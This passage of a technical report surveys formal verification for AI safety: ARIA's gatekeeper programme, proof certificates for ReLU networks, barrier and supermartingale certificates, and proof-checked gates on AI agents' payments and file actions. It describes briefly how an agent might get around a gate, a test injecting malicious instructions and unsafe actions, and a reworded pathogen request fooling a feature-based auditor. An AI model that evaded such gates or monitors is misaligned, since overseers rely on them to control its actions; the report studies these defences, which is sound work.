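The work also had a political aim. Using a simple game-theoretic model, Dalrymple argued that rival developers could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if this approach took less than about 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. He put the current perception at 30 years and 3%, which a convincing demonstration was meant to change.

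ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper and turned to the tools that general models would use. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that for a year every leading model had been more capable than he had expected. He thought that general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities, and that more likely than not no applicant would succeed. He named a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a likely first demonstration. The connections in these systems once ran over dedicated wires but now often cross the internet.

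In a new thesis for *Safeguarded AI*, written in May as programme director, Nora Ammann (2026) gives two reasons for the change. The speed of AI progress led ARIA to move £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit. A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely, which undercut the political plan, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an earlier American programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have always become very laborious as systems grow, but Ammann expects AI to change this.

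In the new thesis, Ammann also accepts part of the critics' argument. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people must still trust is mainly the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the money therefore goes to tools that help people examine these by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Ammann's list of open challenges includes Dickson's last question, how a stranger can know that a proof belongs to the system in front of them, and the question of who should decide which risks are acceptable.

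Ammann names no completed demonstration. As of May 2026, ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but only part of the money for applications. Its *Opportunity seeds* page lists the programme as open, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

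## Certificates for neural networks and the machines they steer

A claim about a neural network's inputs and outputs, like one about any other program's, needs no model of the outside world. An example is the claim that a network's output stays below a certain value for every input in a box, meaning that each input number lies in a given range. Testing can't cover the infinitely many inputs in the box, but for the most common type of network, a finite proof can cover them all.

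### Splitting a network into linear cases

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is $\max(0,x)$, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The unit is active in the first case and inactive in the second. For any given choice of active units, the whole calculation is a set of linear equations.

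Take a single unit, $y=\max(0,x)$, with $x$ between $-1$ and 1. The claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1. To prove it, assume the opposite, $y>1$, and refute this in both cases. If the unit is inactive, $y$ is 0, which contradicts $y>1$ at once. If it is active, then

$$y - x = 0.$$

But $y > 1$ and $x \le 1$, so the left side is positive and the equation can't hold. The certificate consists of the split into two cases and, for the active case, the equation's multiplier, 1.

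With one equation the multiplier looks pointless. A larger network has thousands of equations, and the contradiction may appear only when someone adds them up in the right proportions. Farkas' lemma, a classical theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such proportions exist whenever the constraints have no common solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a version in which $v$ is the list of all variables, $Av=0$ are the equations, and $l \le v \le u$ are the bounds. Either some $v$ satisfies everything, or there is a list of multipliers $\mu$, one for each equation, with

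$$\mu^{\mathsf T} A v < 0 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with } l \le v \le u.$$

A list of multipliers, one for each equation, can prove that a case is impossible. To check the list, a program multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results, and computes the largest value the sum can take. It uses the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. The equations require the sum to be zero, so if its largest possible value is below zero, the case is impossible.

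Isac and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two ReLU units in a row. The inputs are $x_1$, between 2 and 3, and $x_2$, between $-1$ and 1. The first unit receives $b_1=x_1-x_2$ and outputs $f_1$. The second receives $b_2=-2f_1$ and outputs $f_2$, which is also the network's output $y$. A proof that $y$ never lies between 0.25 and 0.5 has three cases:

- If the first unit is inactive, $b_1$ is at most 0. Multiplying the equation $x_1-x_2-b_1=0$ by $-1$ gives $-x_1+x_2+b_1=0$, whose left side is at most $-2+1+0=-1$.
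- If the first unit is active and the second inactive, $f_2$ is 0, but it would have to be at least 0.25.
- If both are active, then $f_1=b_1$ and $b_2$ is at least 0. Add $-2$ times $x_1-x_2-b_1=0$, once $-b_2-2f_1=0$, and $-2$ times $b_1-f_1=0$. The sum is $-2x_1+2x_2-b_2=0$, whose left side is at most $-4+2-0=-2$.

The first case covers both states of the second unit, so three refutations deal with all four combinations. If a claim is false, an input that violates it is an even simpler certificate, and anyone can run that input through the network.

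For true claims, the list of cases can be enormous, because $n$ units have $2^n$ combinations of states. Deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, even for ReLU networks and very simple properties. If every true claim had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the size of the problem, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely.

### Proofs from Marabou and other tools

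Researchers in this field call a program that searches for such proofs a verifier, but in this report it is the prover. Isac and colleagues modified one such program, Marabou, to produce a certificate as it runs. The certificate is a tree that branches wherever Marabou split a unit into its two states, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

Marabou also keeps tightening the bounds on its variables, often thousands of times in one run. Recording a proof of each step would waste memory, because many steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction, so it stores only two lists of multipliers per variable. These are used to derive the variable's current lower and upper bounds directly from the bounds at that point in the tree. When Marabou finds a tighter bound, it overwrites the old list. Some deductions depend on the ReLU function itself. For instance, if a unit's output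 is at most 5, so is its input, but the equations alone don't imply this. Marabou adds these deductions to the proof as lemmas, and the checker accepts them only if they follow a rule from a list fixed in advance.

The test case was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only 300 units and five inputs. Marabou reported that 113 of 180 queries had no violating input, and the proofs for these contained more than 1.46 million refuted cases, about 13,000 per proof. Writing the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. Checking them took 66.5% less time than solving the original problems. With Necula and Lee's packet filters, checking was thousands of times faster than searching. The advantage is much smaller here because the checker has to go through the whole tree.

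The checker rejected 77 of the 1.46 million cases, spread across 16 of the 113 queries. The likely cause was that Marabou calculates with floating-point numbers, whose small rounding errors can accumulate over many operations. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 cases to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it proved each of them in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers had been right, and only some of its multipliers were wrong. However, the proofs didn't cover the step in which Marabou simplifies each problem before the search begins. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production still worked with only some of the program's features two years later.

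Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that itself uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents a replacement that uses exact arithmetic, written in Imandra, a programming language with its own theorem prover. They formally verified the checker's core but left a proof of full soundness for later. Trusting the new checker therefore depends partly on trusting Imandra. With exact arithmetic and verified code, it took an average of about 106 seconds per proof on 90 proofs about a robot's navigation, roughly 2,000 times as long as the old checker's 0.05 seconds.

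The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the size of the proofs by between 37% and 82%. *PICID* (2025) uses the proofs to speed up the verifier's search. The verifier uses the multipliers to identify which combination of unit states caused a contradiction, so it can skip other branches that contain the same combination.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, leave the multipliers out altogether. Their certificate lists only which units are active or inactive in each refuted case. For a small network with four hidden units, the complete list is:

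- unit 4 inactive;
- unit 4 active, unit 2 inactive;
- units 4, 2 and 1 active;
- units 4 and 2 active, unit 1 inactive.

The first line alone rules out eight of the sixteen combinations. The checker confirms that the list leaves no gaps, then uses a linear programming solver to refute each case again. It has 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for leading verifiers, and can check proofs from different verifiers that split cases this way. Duong and colleagues tested it on 400 problems involving 16 networks, some with several thousand units and millions of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). It clearly outperformed earlier checkers. But the trusted base now includes the solver, a commercial program called Gurobi. Marabou's checker is slower, partly because it has more to read, but it needs only addition and multiplication. Duong and colleagues suggest using several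 solvers to guard against a mistake in one.

### What the 2026 competition shows about scale

Verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run them all on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The networks varied greatly in size.

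| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input numbers that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

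Large networks can be verified partly because the claims about them are modest. In image classification, a claim usually concerns one photograph and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a small amount. Even then, the guarantee may fail for many photographs. One network in the competition, trained with verification in mind, classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% that the answer would stay correct under every change of up to 2/255 of a pixel's range. It reached no answer within 1,000 seconds for another 6.6%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 57.2% and a proven accuracy of 35.5%.

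Most of the "safe" answers in the competition came without a certificate that the organisers could check. α,β-CROWN reported that 1,982 claims held, and the organisers accepted such a report unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. They gave 10 points for a right answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one. Even so, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and the winner had one such result. Another tool, SobolBox, tries many inputs and declares a network safe if the outputs it finds don't violate the property. Its author describes these answers as unsound. Ladner and colleagues call requiring proofs a longer-term goal.

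Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built the runner-up, Vibecheck, with Claude Code in two months, and it solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error. If it also produced certificates, nobody would need to decide how far to trust a verifier that an AI had written.

Rounding caused problems here too. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a claim while another refuted a looser version of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to meet the original specification exactly, and the organisers calculated the network's output with one fixed version of the software. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same network can give slightly different outputs on different software, while many proofs assume exact real arithmetic. When a claim holds by a tiny margin, a proof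 that is correct for the ideal network may not hold for the one that runs.

### How far this is from a language model

No verifier can handle the whole of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, although it has fewer parameters (124 million) than the largest image network in the competition. One reason is that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, multiplies calculated quantities by one another in its attention layers, so fixing which units are active doesn't make it linear. Verifiers can enclose the possible results of each layer in a simple shape, but the shapes tend to grow from layer to layer until they include almost any result.

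The claims are also harder to prove. People want to know how a language model behaves on every text, not just on a small box of inputs around one example. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only try inputs and observe outputs may have to try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or pieces of words, there are about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens. A proof has to exploit structure in both the model and the set of texts it covers.

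The competition's sentence classifier is an example of what can be verified today. One of its tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns the sentence into numbers, and the verifier examines only the small network that classifies those numbers. The box contains the numbers for a sentence and for a set of its paraphrases. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but not paraphrases that the language model places outside it.

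### Shortening proofs by understanding the network

A proof may have to go through millions of cases when the verifier treats a network as an arbitrary collection of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which calculation a network performs internally, might make such a proof shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tests this idea on small transformers that read $K$ numbers and return the largest.

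One can always prove how accurate such a model is by running it on every input. With 64 possible numbers and $K=4$, that takes $64^4$ runs, nearly 17 million. If a researcher has found that the attention layer picks out the largest number and another part copies it to the output, a proof can instead bound how reliably each part performs its step, without testing every combination.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form. A program receives the network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $E$, and returns a lower bound on accuracy:

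$$\text{accuracy}(\theta) \ge V(\theta, E).$$

The bound must be valid even if the explanation is bad. A bad explanation leads to a weak bound or a long proof, so researchers can use the result to judge explanations as well as networks. Gross and colleagues found that more understanding gave shorter proofs, and that bounds were tighter when the explanation matched the model better.

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was what they call structureless errors. An explanation describes the weights only approximately, and the remainder looks like noise. In practice these errors may mostly cancel out, but a proof has to assume the worst case at every step, and the worst-case errors add up. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead, which might work for larger models but would no longer give a proof. Their transformers also had only one layer and lacked the multilayer perceptrons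 (blocks of ordinary units like those described above) that language models contain.

Later work has moved towards language models, one layer at a time. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, taking about one second per sample. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examine the simplified networks that researchers often substitute for a layer to identify its "features", such as a feature for dangerous pathogens. In one example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features for disease, but when words are replaced with synonyms, the strongest features concern workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would let the reworded request through.

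Ladner and Althoff adapted a verifier to prove how far such a substitute can differ from the real layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the substitute reduced the proven bound on this difference by about 90%. But the features remained unstable. Of the 20 strongest, there were only two or three that the verifier could guarantee would stay among the strongest. This instability may come partly from GPT-2 itself, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

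One proposal for covering a complete model is to prove, for each block of layers, that every input from one box produces an output inside the next block's box. The guarantees would then connect from the first block to the last, but so far they don't. At layer 6, for example, the box was about five times too small.

### Barrier certificates

If a machine repeats the same step, one such box is enough to prove things about its behaviour over unlimited time, provided that every step that starts inside the box also ends inside it. The ACAS Xu proofs establish only which advice the networks give. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how aircraft move.

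Let $x$ be the state of a machine and its surroundings, and let $x'=F(x,w)$ be the state one step later. $F$ combines the controller with the world model, and $w$ is a disturbance from a known range, such as wind. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that meets three conditions:

- $B(x)\le 0$ in every state where the machine may start;
- $B(x)>0$ in every unsafe state;
- if $B(x)\le 0$, then $B(F(x,w))\le 0$ for every possible disturbance.

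The condition $B(x)\le 0$ is thus an invariant, like those in proofs about programs, and the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose $x$ is a vehicle's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step the controller removes a fifth of the deviation, and the wind adds up to 0.1 metres in either direction:

$$x' = 0.8x + w, \qquad |w|\le 0.1.$$

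The vehicle starts within 0.4 metres of the centre, and anything beyond 0.5 is unsafe. The function $B(x)=|x|-0.5$ is a barrier certificate. It is at most $-0.1$ at the start and positive in every unsafe state. For the third condition, take any $x$ with $|x|\le 0.5$. Then

$$|x'| \le 0.8\,|x| + |w| \le 0.8\cdot 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.$$

The vehicle therefore never leaves the safe region, however the wind varies. But this guarantee leaves no room for error in the model. If the wind can add 0.11 metres, a vehicle at 0.5 may move to 0.51.

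One could instead calculate the reachable states step by step. After $n$ steps the vehicle is within $0.5-0.1\cdot 0.8^n$ metres of the centre, which gives 0.42 after one step, 0.436 after two and about 0.489 after ten. This method covers only the steps that are calculated, whereas the barrier certificate covers every step with one inequality.

The function $B$ in this example is itself a ReLU network with two units, since $|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Adding 0.8 times the bound $x\le 0.5$ to the bound $w\le 0.1$ gives $x'\le 0.5$, so the vehicle cannot leave on the right, where $x'>0.5$. The left side works the same way. A checker can therefore verify the barrier certificate with multipliers and case splits, as it does for any other ReLU network.

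Lyapunov functions, which are related to barrier certificates but older, can prove that a machine settles at a desired resting point. Such a function is zero at that point and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. Without wind, $V(x)=x^2$ is a Lyapunov function for the vehicle, because each step reduces its value from $x^2$ to $(0.8x)^2=0.64x^2$. The vehicle therefore approaches the centre of the lane. With wind it may never settle there, but the barrier certificate still proves that it stays within half a metre of the centre.

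### Supermartingale certificates

A barrier certificate allows for every disturbance in a fixed range, however unlikely. Some disturbances have no useful limit: a gust of any strength may be possible, though strong ones are rare. In that case one can try to prove that failure is improbable. A supermartingale certificate is a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't increase on average from any safe state:

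$$\mathbb{E}[V(x')\mid x] \le V(x).$$

If $V$ is 0.01 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%. To see why, imagine a very large number of runs, and stop each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of $V$ over all runs is 0.01 at first and never rises. Let $p$ be the fraction of runs that have become unsafe after $n$ steps. Each of these has a value of at least 1, and the others have at least 0, so the average is at least $p$. Therefore

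$$p \le \mathbb{E}[V(x_n)] \le V(x_0) = 0.01.$$

This holds for every $n$, so it also limits the chance of failure over unlimited time.

For a concrete case, put a robot two steps from the edge of a platform that extends without limit in the other direction. Every second it moves one step towards the edge with probability 1/11, and one step away with probability 10/11. Let $d$ be its distance from the edge and $V=10^{-d}$. At the edge $V$ is 1, and at the start it is 0.01. The average value after a step is

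$$\tfrac{1}{11}\cdot 10^{-(d-1)} + \tfrac{10}{11}\cdot 10^{-(d+1)} = 10^{-d}\left(\tfrac{10}{11}+\tfrac{1}{11}\right) = 10^{-d},$$

exactly what it was before. The robot will therefore fall with a probability of at most 1%, even if it walks forever. The guarantee doesn't shrink over time, as the one for an unreliable world model did, because this robot tends to move away from danger. If every state carried the same chance of sudden failure, the robot would fail sooner or later, and no function with a starting value below 1 could meet the conditions.

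A stronger kind of certificate proves that a machine will probably reach a goal before it reaches anything unsafe. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses one for systems that change continuously under random influences. In its theorem, if the certificate is at least $\beta$ on the unsafe states, the chance of success is at least $1-1/\beta$, so a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 100. This is the same argument on a different scale, with starting values of up to 1 instead of 0.01. For the guarantee to cover reaching the goal, the value must also fall on average until the machine arrives.

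### Training a network to be the certificate

The functions above were easy to find because the machines were very simple. For a complicated machine with a neural controller, nobody may be able to write one down, but a second network can serve as $B$ or $V$. The learner tests this network on many sample states and adjusts the network's weights wherever it violates a condition. Good results on the samples don't prove that the conditions hold in between, so a verifier then searches the whole region for violations. Any it finds become new training examples, and the process starts again.

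With the vehicle, for instance, a learner might propose the boundary 0.45 instead of 0.5. The verifier returns a counterexample in which the vehicle starts at 0.45 and, with a gust of 0.1, moves to 0.46. Every boundary below 0.5 has such a counterexample, but 0.5 passes. If the learner never finds a network that passes, the machine may still be safe, but it has no certificate.

It may help to train the controller along with its certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* explains that existing controllers often can't guarantee a high enough chance of success. Engineers then retrain the controller and try to certify it again, with little indication of what it should do differently. Learning the controller and certificate together provides that information during training.

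The final check can take two forms. The first divides the states into small cells and tests one point in each. If a condition's margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no point in a cell is further than $r$ from the tested one, a margin of at least $Lr$ at the tested point proves the condition for the whole cell. The number of cells rises steeply with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 100 divisions per quantity, two quantities need 10,000 cells and six need a trillion.

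The other is to combine the certificate, the controller and the world model into one large network and give it to an ordinary verifier. The cersyve benchmark, which Yujie Yang and colleagues proposed for the competition, works this way. The 2026 edition contained 12 such networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, from control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. For each network, the verifier had to prove over the entire range of states that the region marked as safe contains no forbidden state and that no step leads out of it. The time limits for all 12 problems totalled about 18 minutes. A second benchmark consisted of 80 problems on Lyapunov stability, with a network of 275 parameters and six inputs.

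These networks are tiny compared with the image classifiers, but the claims about them are much stronger, since they cover every state the machine is supposed to operate in and all the steps that follow. Ammann, whose list of certificates for ARIA's toolkit includes barrier functions and supermartingales, wants to extend the method to systems such as a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. A grid has far more than six quantities to track, so both the verifiers and the learners would have to improve a great deal.

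## Certificates for what an AI agent says and does

No verifier can handle a whole language model, but proving something about a single answer or proposed action is far easier because the input and output are fixed. The model's size doesn't matter as long as a program checks the proposal before anything happens.

### A payment with a proof attached

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent must send the bank instructions as a typed action instead of free text. The action is $\mathrm{pay}(p,m)$, where $p$ is a payee and $m$ is an amount in euros. As preconditions, the company requires that the amount be within the balance $b$ and that the payee be on the list $A$ of approved suppliers.

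Programmers write such rules as Hoare triples, which the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. The triple $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ means that if $P$ holds before the command $C$ runs, and $C$ finishes, then $Q$ holds afterwards. For the payment, the triple is

$$\{\text{balance}=b,\ 0<m\le b,\ p\in A\}\ \ \mathrm{pay}(p,m)\ \ \{\text{balance}=b-m\ge 0\}.$$

Someone proves this triple once, from a description of what the command does. After that, each payment only needs a proof that the preconditions hold for its own values. Suppose the balance is 1,000 euros, and an approved supplier called Northfield has sent an invoice for 40 chairs at 10 euros each. The agent proposes $\mathrm{pay}(\text{Northfield},400)$ and attaches a proof consisting of a calculation that $0<400\le 1{,}000$ and Northfield's position on the list of approved suppliers. The checker takes the balance and the list from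 the company's records, never from the agent, then confirms both parts of the proof and releases the payment. If the agent proposes 1,200 euros instead, no valid proof exists, so a sound checker will refuse the payment whatever the agent attaches.

Hoare's rules also cover sequences. If $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ and $\{Q\}\,D\,\{R\}$ both hold, then running $C$ and then $D$ leads from $P$ to $R$. After the first payment the balance is 600 euros. If an agent now proposes to pay another supplier 700 euros, with a proof based on the old balance of 1,000, the proposal will fail, because the second payment has to start from the state where the first one ended.

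Koomullil built certificates in Lean for the actions of AI agents. Each certificate records the action, its arguments, and the states before and after it. It also contains proofs that the precondition held, that the postcondition holds, and that the action leads from the first state to the second. Lean's kernel checks these proofs, which use no axioms. Only the precondition check can prevent an action, because the postcondition can't be checked until the action has run.

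Koomullil tested the method on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which tidied files in an isolated environment. Koomullil originally planned to hide malicious instructions in the material the agent read, but GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of them, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly among the agent's proposals. Without a gate, all 18 went through. A list of forbidden patterns stopped 5, and the conditions checked in Lean stopped 12. Neither blocked any of six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files.

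Koomullil had set a target of 95% in advance, and 12 out of 18 is 67%, though the true rate is uncertain with so few cases. But the checker made no mistake in the other six cases. Five were deletions within the rules' limit of five, so it is questionable whether the test should have counted them as unsafe. The sixth moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files was missing the condition on a file's age.

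### When the outcome is uncertain

The checker hardly needs a proof for conditions as simple as these, because it could compare 400 with 1,000 itself. Proofs become useful when a rule has to hold in many possible situations, for instance regardless of what fee the bank adds or what other payments go through in the meantime.

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, designed a system for this case. The agent runs inside an isolated environment, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of tools. Each tool has a model $D$, where $D(i,s,s')$ means that a call with input $i$ in state $s$ may lead to state $s'$. Let $C(s)$ mean that the agreed clauses hold in state $s$, and let $v$ be the part of the state that the agent can see. For each call, the agent must prove

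$$\forall s:\ \bigl(\mathrm{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s)\bigr)\Rightarrow \bigl(\exists s'\, D(i,s,s')\bigr)\wedge \forall s'\bigl(D(i,s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\bigr).$$

For every state that looks the same to the agent and satisfies the clauses, the model must list at least one outcome of the call, and every outcome it lists must also satisfy the clauses. If the model were allowed to list no outcomes, "every outcome is acceptable" would be trivially true, and the call would pass even though nobody knew what it would do.

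Suppose the clause requires that the balance never fall below zero, and suppose the bank may charge a fee of up to 5 euros per payment. With 600 euros in the account, the agent can prove that a payment of 595 euros is safe, but not a payment of 596, even if the bank usually charges less.

Finding and checking a proof also takes time, and the balance may change in the meantime. The Airlock keeps running control steps while the agent works, so the agent states how many of these steps its proof allows for. If standing orders can take 10 euros during each step and the proof has to stay valid for three steps, the agent can pay at most $600-30-5=565$ euros.

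Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the clauses then hold at every moment, even if a hostile agent chooses the requests and proofs. The proof's main assumptions are that the checker is sound, that the control steps themselves respect the clauses, that the Airlock runs as specified, and that each model covers everything its tool can do. They formalised the framework in Lean, whose kernel also checks the proof attached to each call. They did not measure whether agents can find such proofs in time and still do useful work, but left that to later research.

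Their main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a family's trip for at most 2,000 euros, using only hotels that a language model with a fixed prompt rates at least 7 out of 10. Both sides have agreed in advance to accept the model's ratings. The agent wants to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the checker refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one and gets a 5. When it requests another, the system returns the recorded 5. For a hotel that passes, the kernel proves only that the recorded rating is at least 7, not that the family will like the hotel.

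None of this works if the agent can get around the gate, for example by logging in to the bank itself. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a related system, which issues a certificate for an agent's action only if the record of its execution meets a fixed set of conditions. The paper lists assumptions about the deployment separately from those about cryptography. The most demanding is that the record is complete, which holds if only the component that carries out the actions has the necessary passwords and keys.

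One can also verify the software layer around an agent once, for every action the agent might emit, instead of requiring a proof for each action. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for a small agent framework.

### When the invoice is false

Suppose Northfield never delivered the chairs. The preconditions require only that the balance be sufficient and that Northfield be on the list, not that Northfield be owed money, so the agent's proof is still valid and the checker releases the money.

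A better rule can stop some kinds of fraud. For example, a criminal might send an invoice in Northfield's name with a different account number. The checker allows the payment if the approved list contains names, but refuses it if the list contains account numbers. A list of account numbers doesn't help when the account is genuine but the delivery never happened.

Ciliberto and colleagues name two conditions that connect a proof about records with safety in the world. Fidelity means that the records describe the world correctly. Adequacy means that whenever correct records satisfy the clauses, the world is safe:

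$$\rho(w,s)\wedge C(s)\Rightarrow \mathit{Safe}(w),$$

where $\rho(w,s)$ means that the records $s$ correctly describe the world $w$. Which condition the false invoice violates depends on what the records contain. "We received an invoice from Northfield for 400 euros" is true, but a rule that relies on it doesn't protect the company from paying for nothing, so adequacy fails. If a program has turned the invoice into the entry "we owe Northfield 400 euros", the entry is false, and fidelity fails.

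The company could also require a matching purchase order and a delivery note signed by the warehouse. This stops the false invoice unless the delivery note is false too. Each added condition makes fraud harder but adds another record that somebody has to assume is accurate. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest agreeing in writing, before the agent starts, on who is responsible for each assumption.

*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework called proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a condition $\varphi(x,y)$ on signed inputs $x$ and an AI's output $y$, and the AI supplies a proof that the condition holds. A program must always be able to decide whether the condition holds. The condition may be a logical formula whose "for every" ranges over a limited set, such as the lines of an invoice, or a statement about how a signal behaves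 over a limited time, such as a car's distance from the vehicle ahead during the next ten seconds. The framework does not cover free prose, the truth of the inputs or the correctness of the condition itself.

Formal tools, including the proof assistant Rocq, do the checking. Avni and colleagues demonstrate the framework with working implementations for tax calculations, self-driving cars and the transparency of recommendations. They also have the user record a cryptographic commitment before acting on an output. It covers the inputs, the condition, the output, the proof and the checker's version, and it is stored on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. If the invoice turns out to be false, the ledger doesn't recover the money, but an auditor can see exactly what the company relied on, and the company can't deny it.

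### Comparing the invoice with other documents

Requiring a matching purchase order means deciding whether the order and the invoice describe the same goods. The order may list "stacking chairs, grey" and the invoice "seating, 40 units", and no formula can determine whether they match. In Koomullil's certificates for model pipelines, language models make such judgements, and the certificates prove only what follows from the judgements.

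One of these certificates concerns an answer based on retrieved documents. A language model splits the answer into separate claims. For each claim and each document, a model then estimates how far the document supports the claim, how far it contradicts it, and how far it does neither. If the best supporting score reaches a threshold and the best contradicting score doesn't, the claim is "supported". With only the contradicting score above its threshold it is "contradicted", with both it is "contested", and with neither it is "unknown". The system releases the answer only if

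$$W^+\ge\theta_e \quad\text{and}\quad W^-+W^\pm\le\theta_r,$$

where $W^+$, $W^-$ and $W^\pm$ are the shares of supported, contradicted and contested claims, weighted by importance, and $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$ are thresholds. The second condition catches errors that an overall score can hide. In Koomullil's example, a medical recommendation has 95% support, but the drug's own label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough for it.

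Koomullil tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, after inserting contradictions. The certificate caught all the contradictions and blocked 6.4% of good answers. A method that compares the wording of texts blocked 26.6% of good answers when set to catch all the contradictions. This was the third version of the test, and Koomullil had revised the hypotheses along the way, so a new test on other documents would be useful.

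Lean's kernel checks the classification and the sums, but it can't check the scores. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* compares such a system to a verified calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures that someone types in. Koomullil sorts everything the certificates may assume into four groups:

- Lean's three standard axioms, which state that propositions that imply each other are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty type, and that grouping related elements into classes makes them equal;
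- theorems of ordinary mathematics that Lean's library doesn't yet contain in a suitable form;
- cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint;
- judgements by a language model or a person, and similar facts about how a model runs.

Formal proofs can eventually replace the mathematical placeholders, and Koomullil expects the cryptographic assumptions to become removable too. The five assumptions in the last group will remain: that paraphrases keep the meaning of a text, that the scores for supporting and contradicting evidence are right, that the split into claims is faithful, that a model isn't overconfident in its reasoning steps, and that repeated samples from a model are independent. For each, Koomullil wants whoever deploys the system to publish test results and repeat the tests regularly.

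Rechecking a certificate usually takes less than a tenth of a second. Producing one can take a lot of computation, because a model may have to compare every claim with every document. Koomullil roughly estimates that the most demanding configurations use 5 to 20 times as much computation as an answer without certificates, which may be worthwhile for a medical recommendation but not for casual conversation.

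### Typed reasoning steps

Even when all the documents are genuine, an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from them. Suppose the chairs did arrive, but the company's contract with Northfield gives a 5% discount on orders of 30 or more. The agent writes "40 chairs at 10 euros each, so we owe 400 euros", but the right amount is 380 euros. Two recent systems try to certify a language model's chain of thought, the steps it writes towards an answer, without translating those steps fully into a formal language.

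*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) starts from the Curry-Howard correspondence, which treats a proof as a well-typed program, and reasons that a sound chain of reasoning should look like one too. Perrier had GPT-5 label its steps with names such as "Compute-Add" and "Compute-Mul". A program assigns each line to a rule, mostly by matching text patterns and otherwise by asking GPT-5. The program then checks types and units, so it rejects the sum of 40 chairs and 10 euros. The valid steps form a graph, and a certificate requires a path through it from the facts in the question to the answer.

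Despite the name, this isn't a proof in the Curry-Howard sense, and no proof kernel is involved. The stricter of Perrier's two standards requires that 80% of the steps satisfy their rule's preconditions, that 80% of the operations have consistent units, and that the path exists. A real proof can't have a fifth of its steps missing. The types are also too weak to express what matters in most problems. For example, multiplying 40 chairs by 10 euros gives a well-typed amount in euros even if the problem includes a discount.

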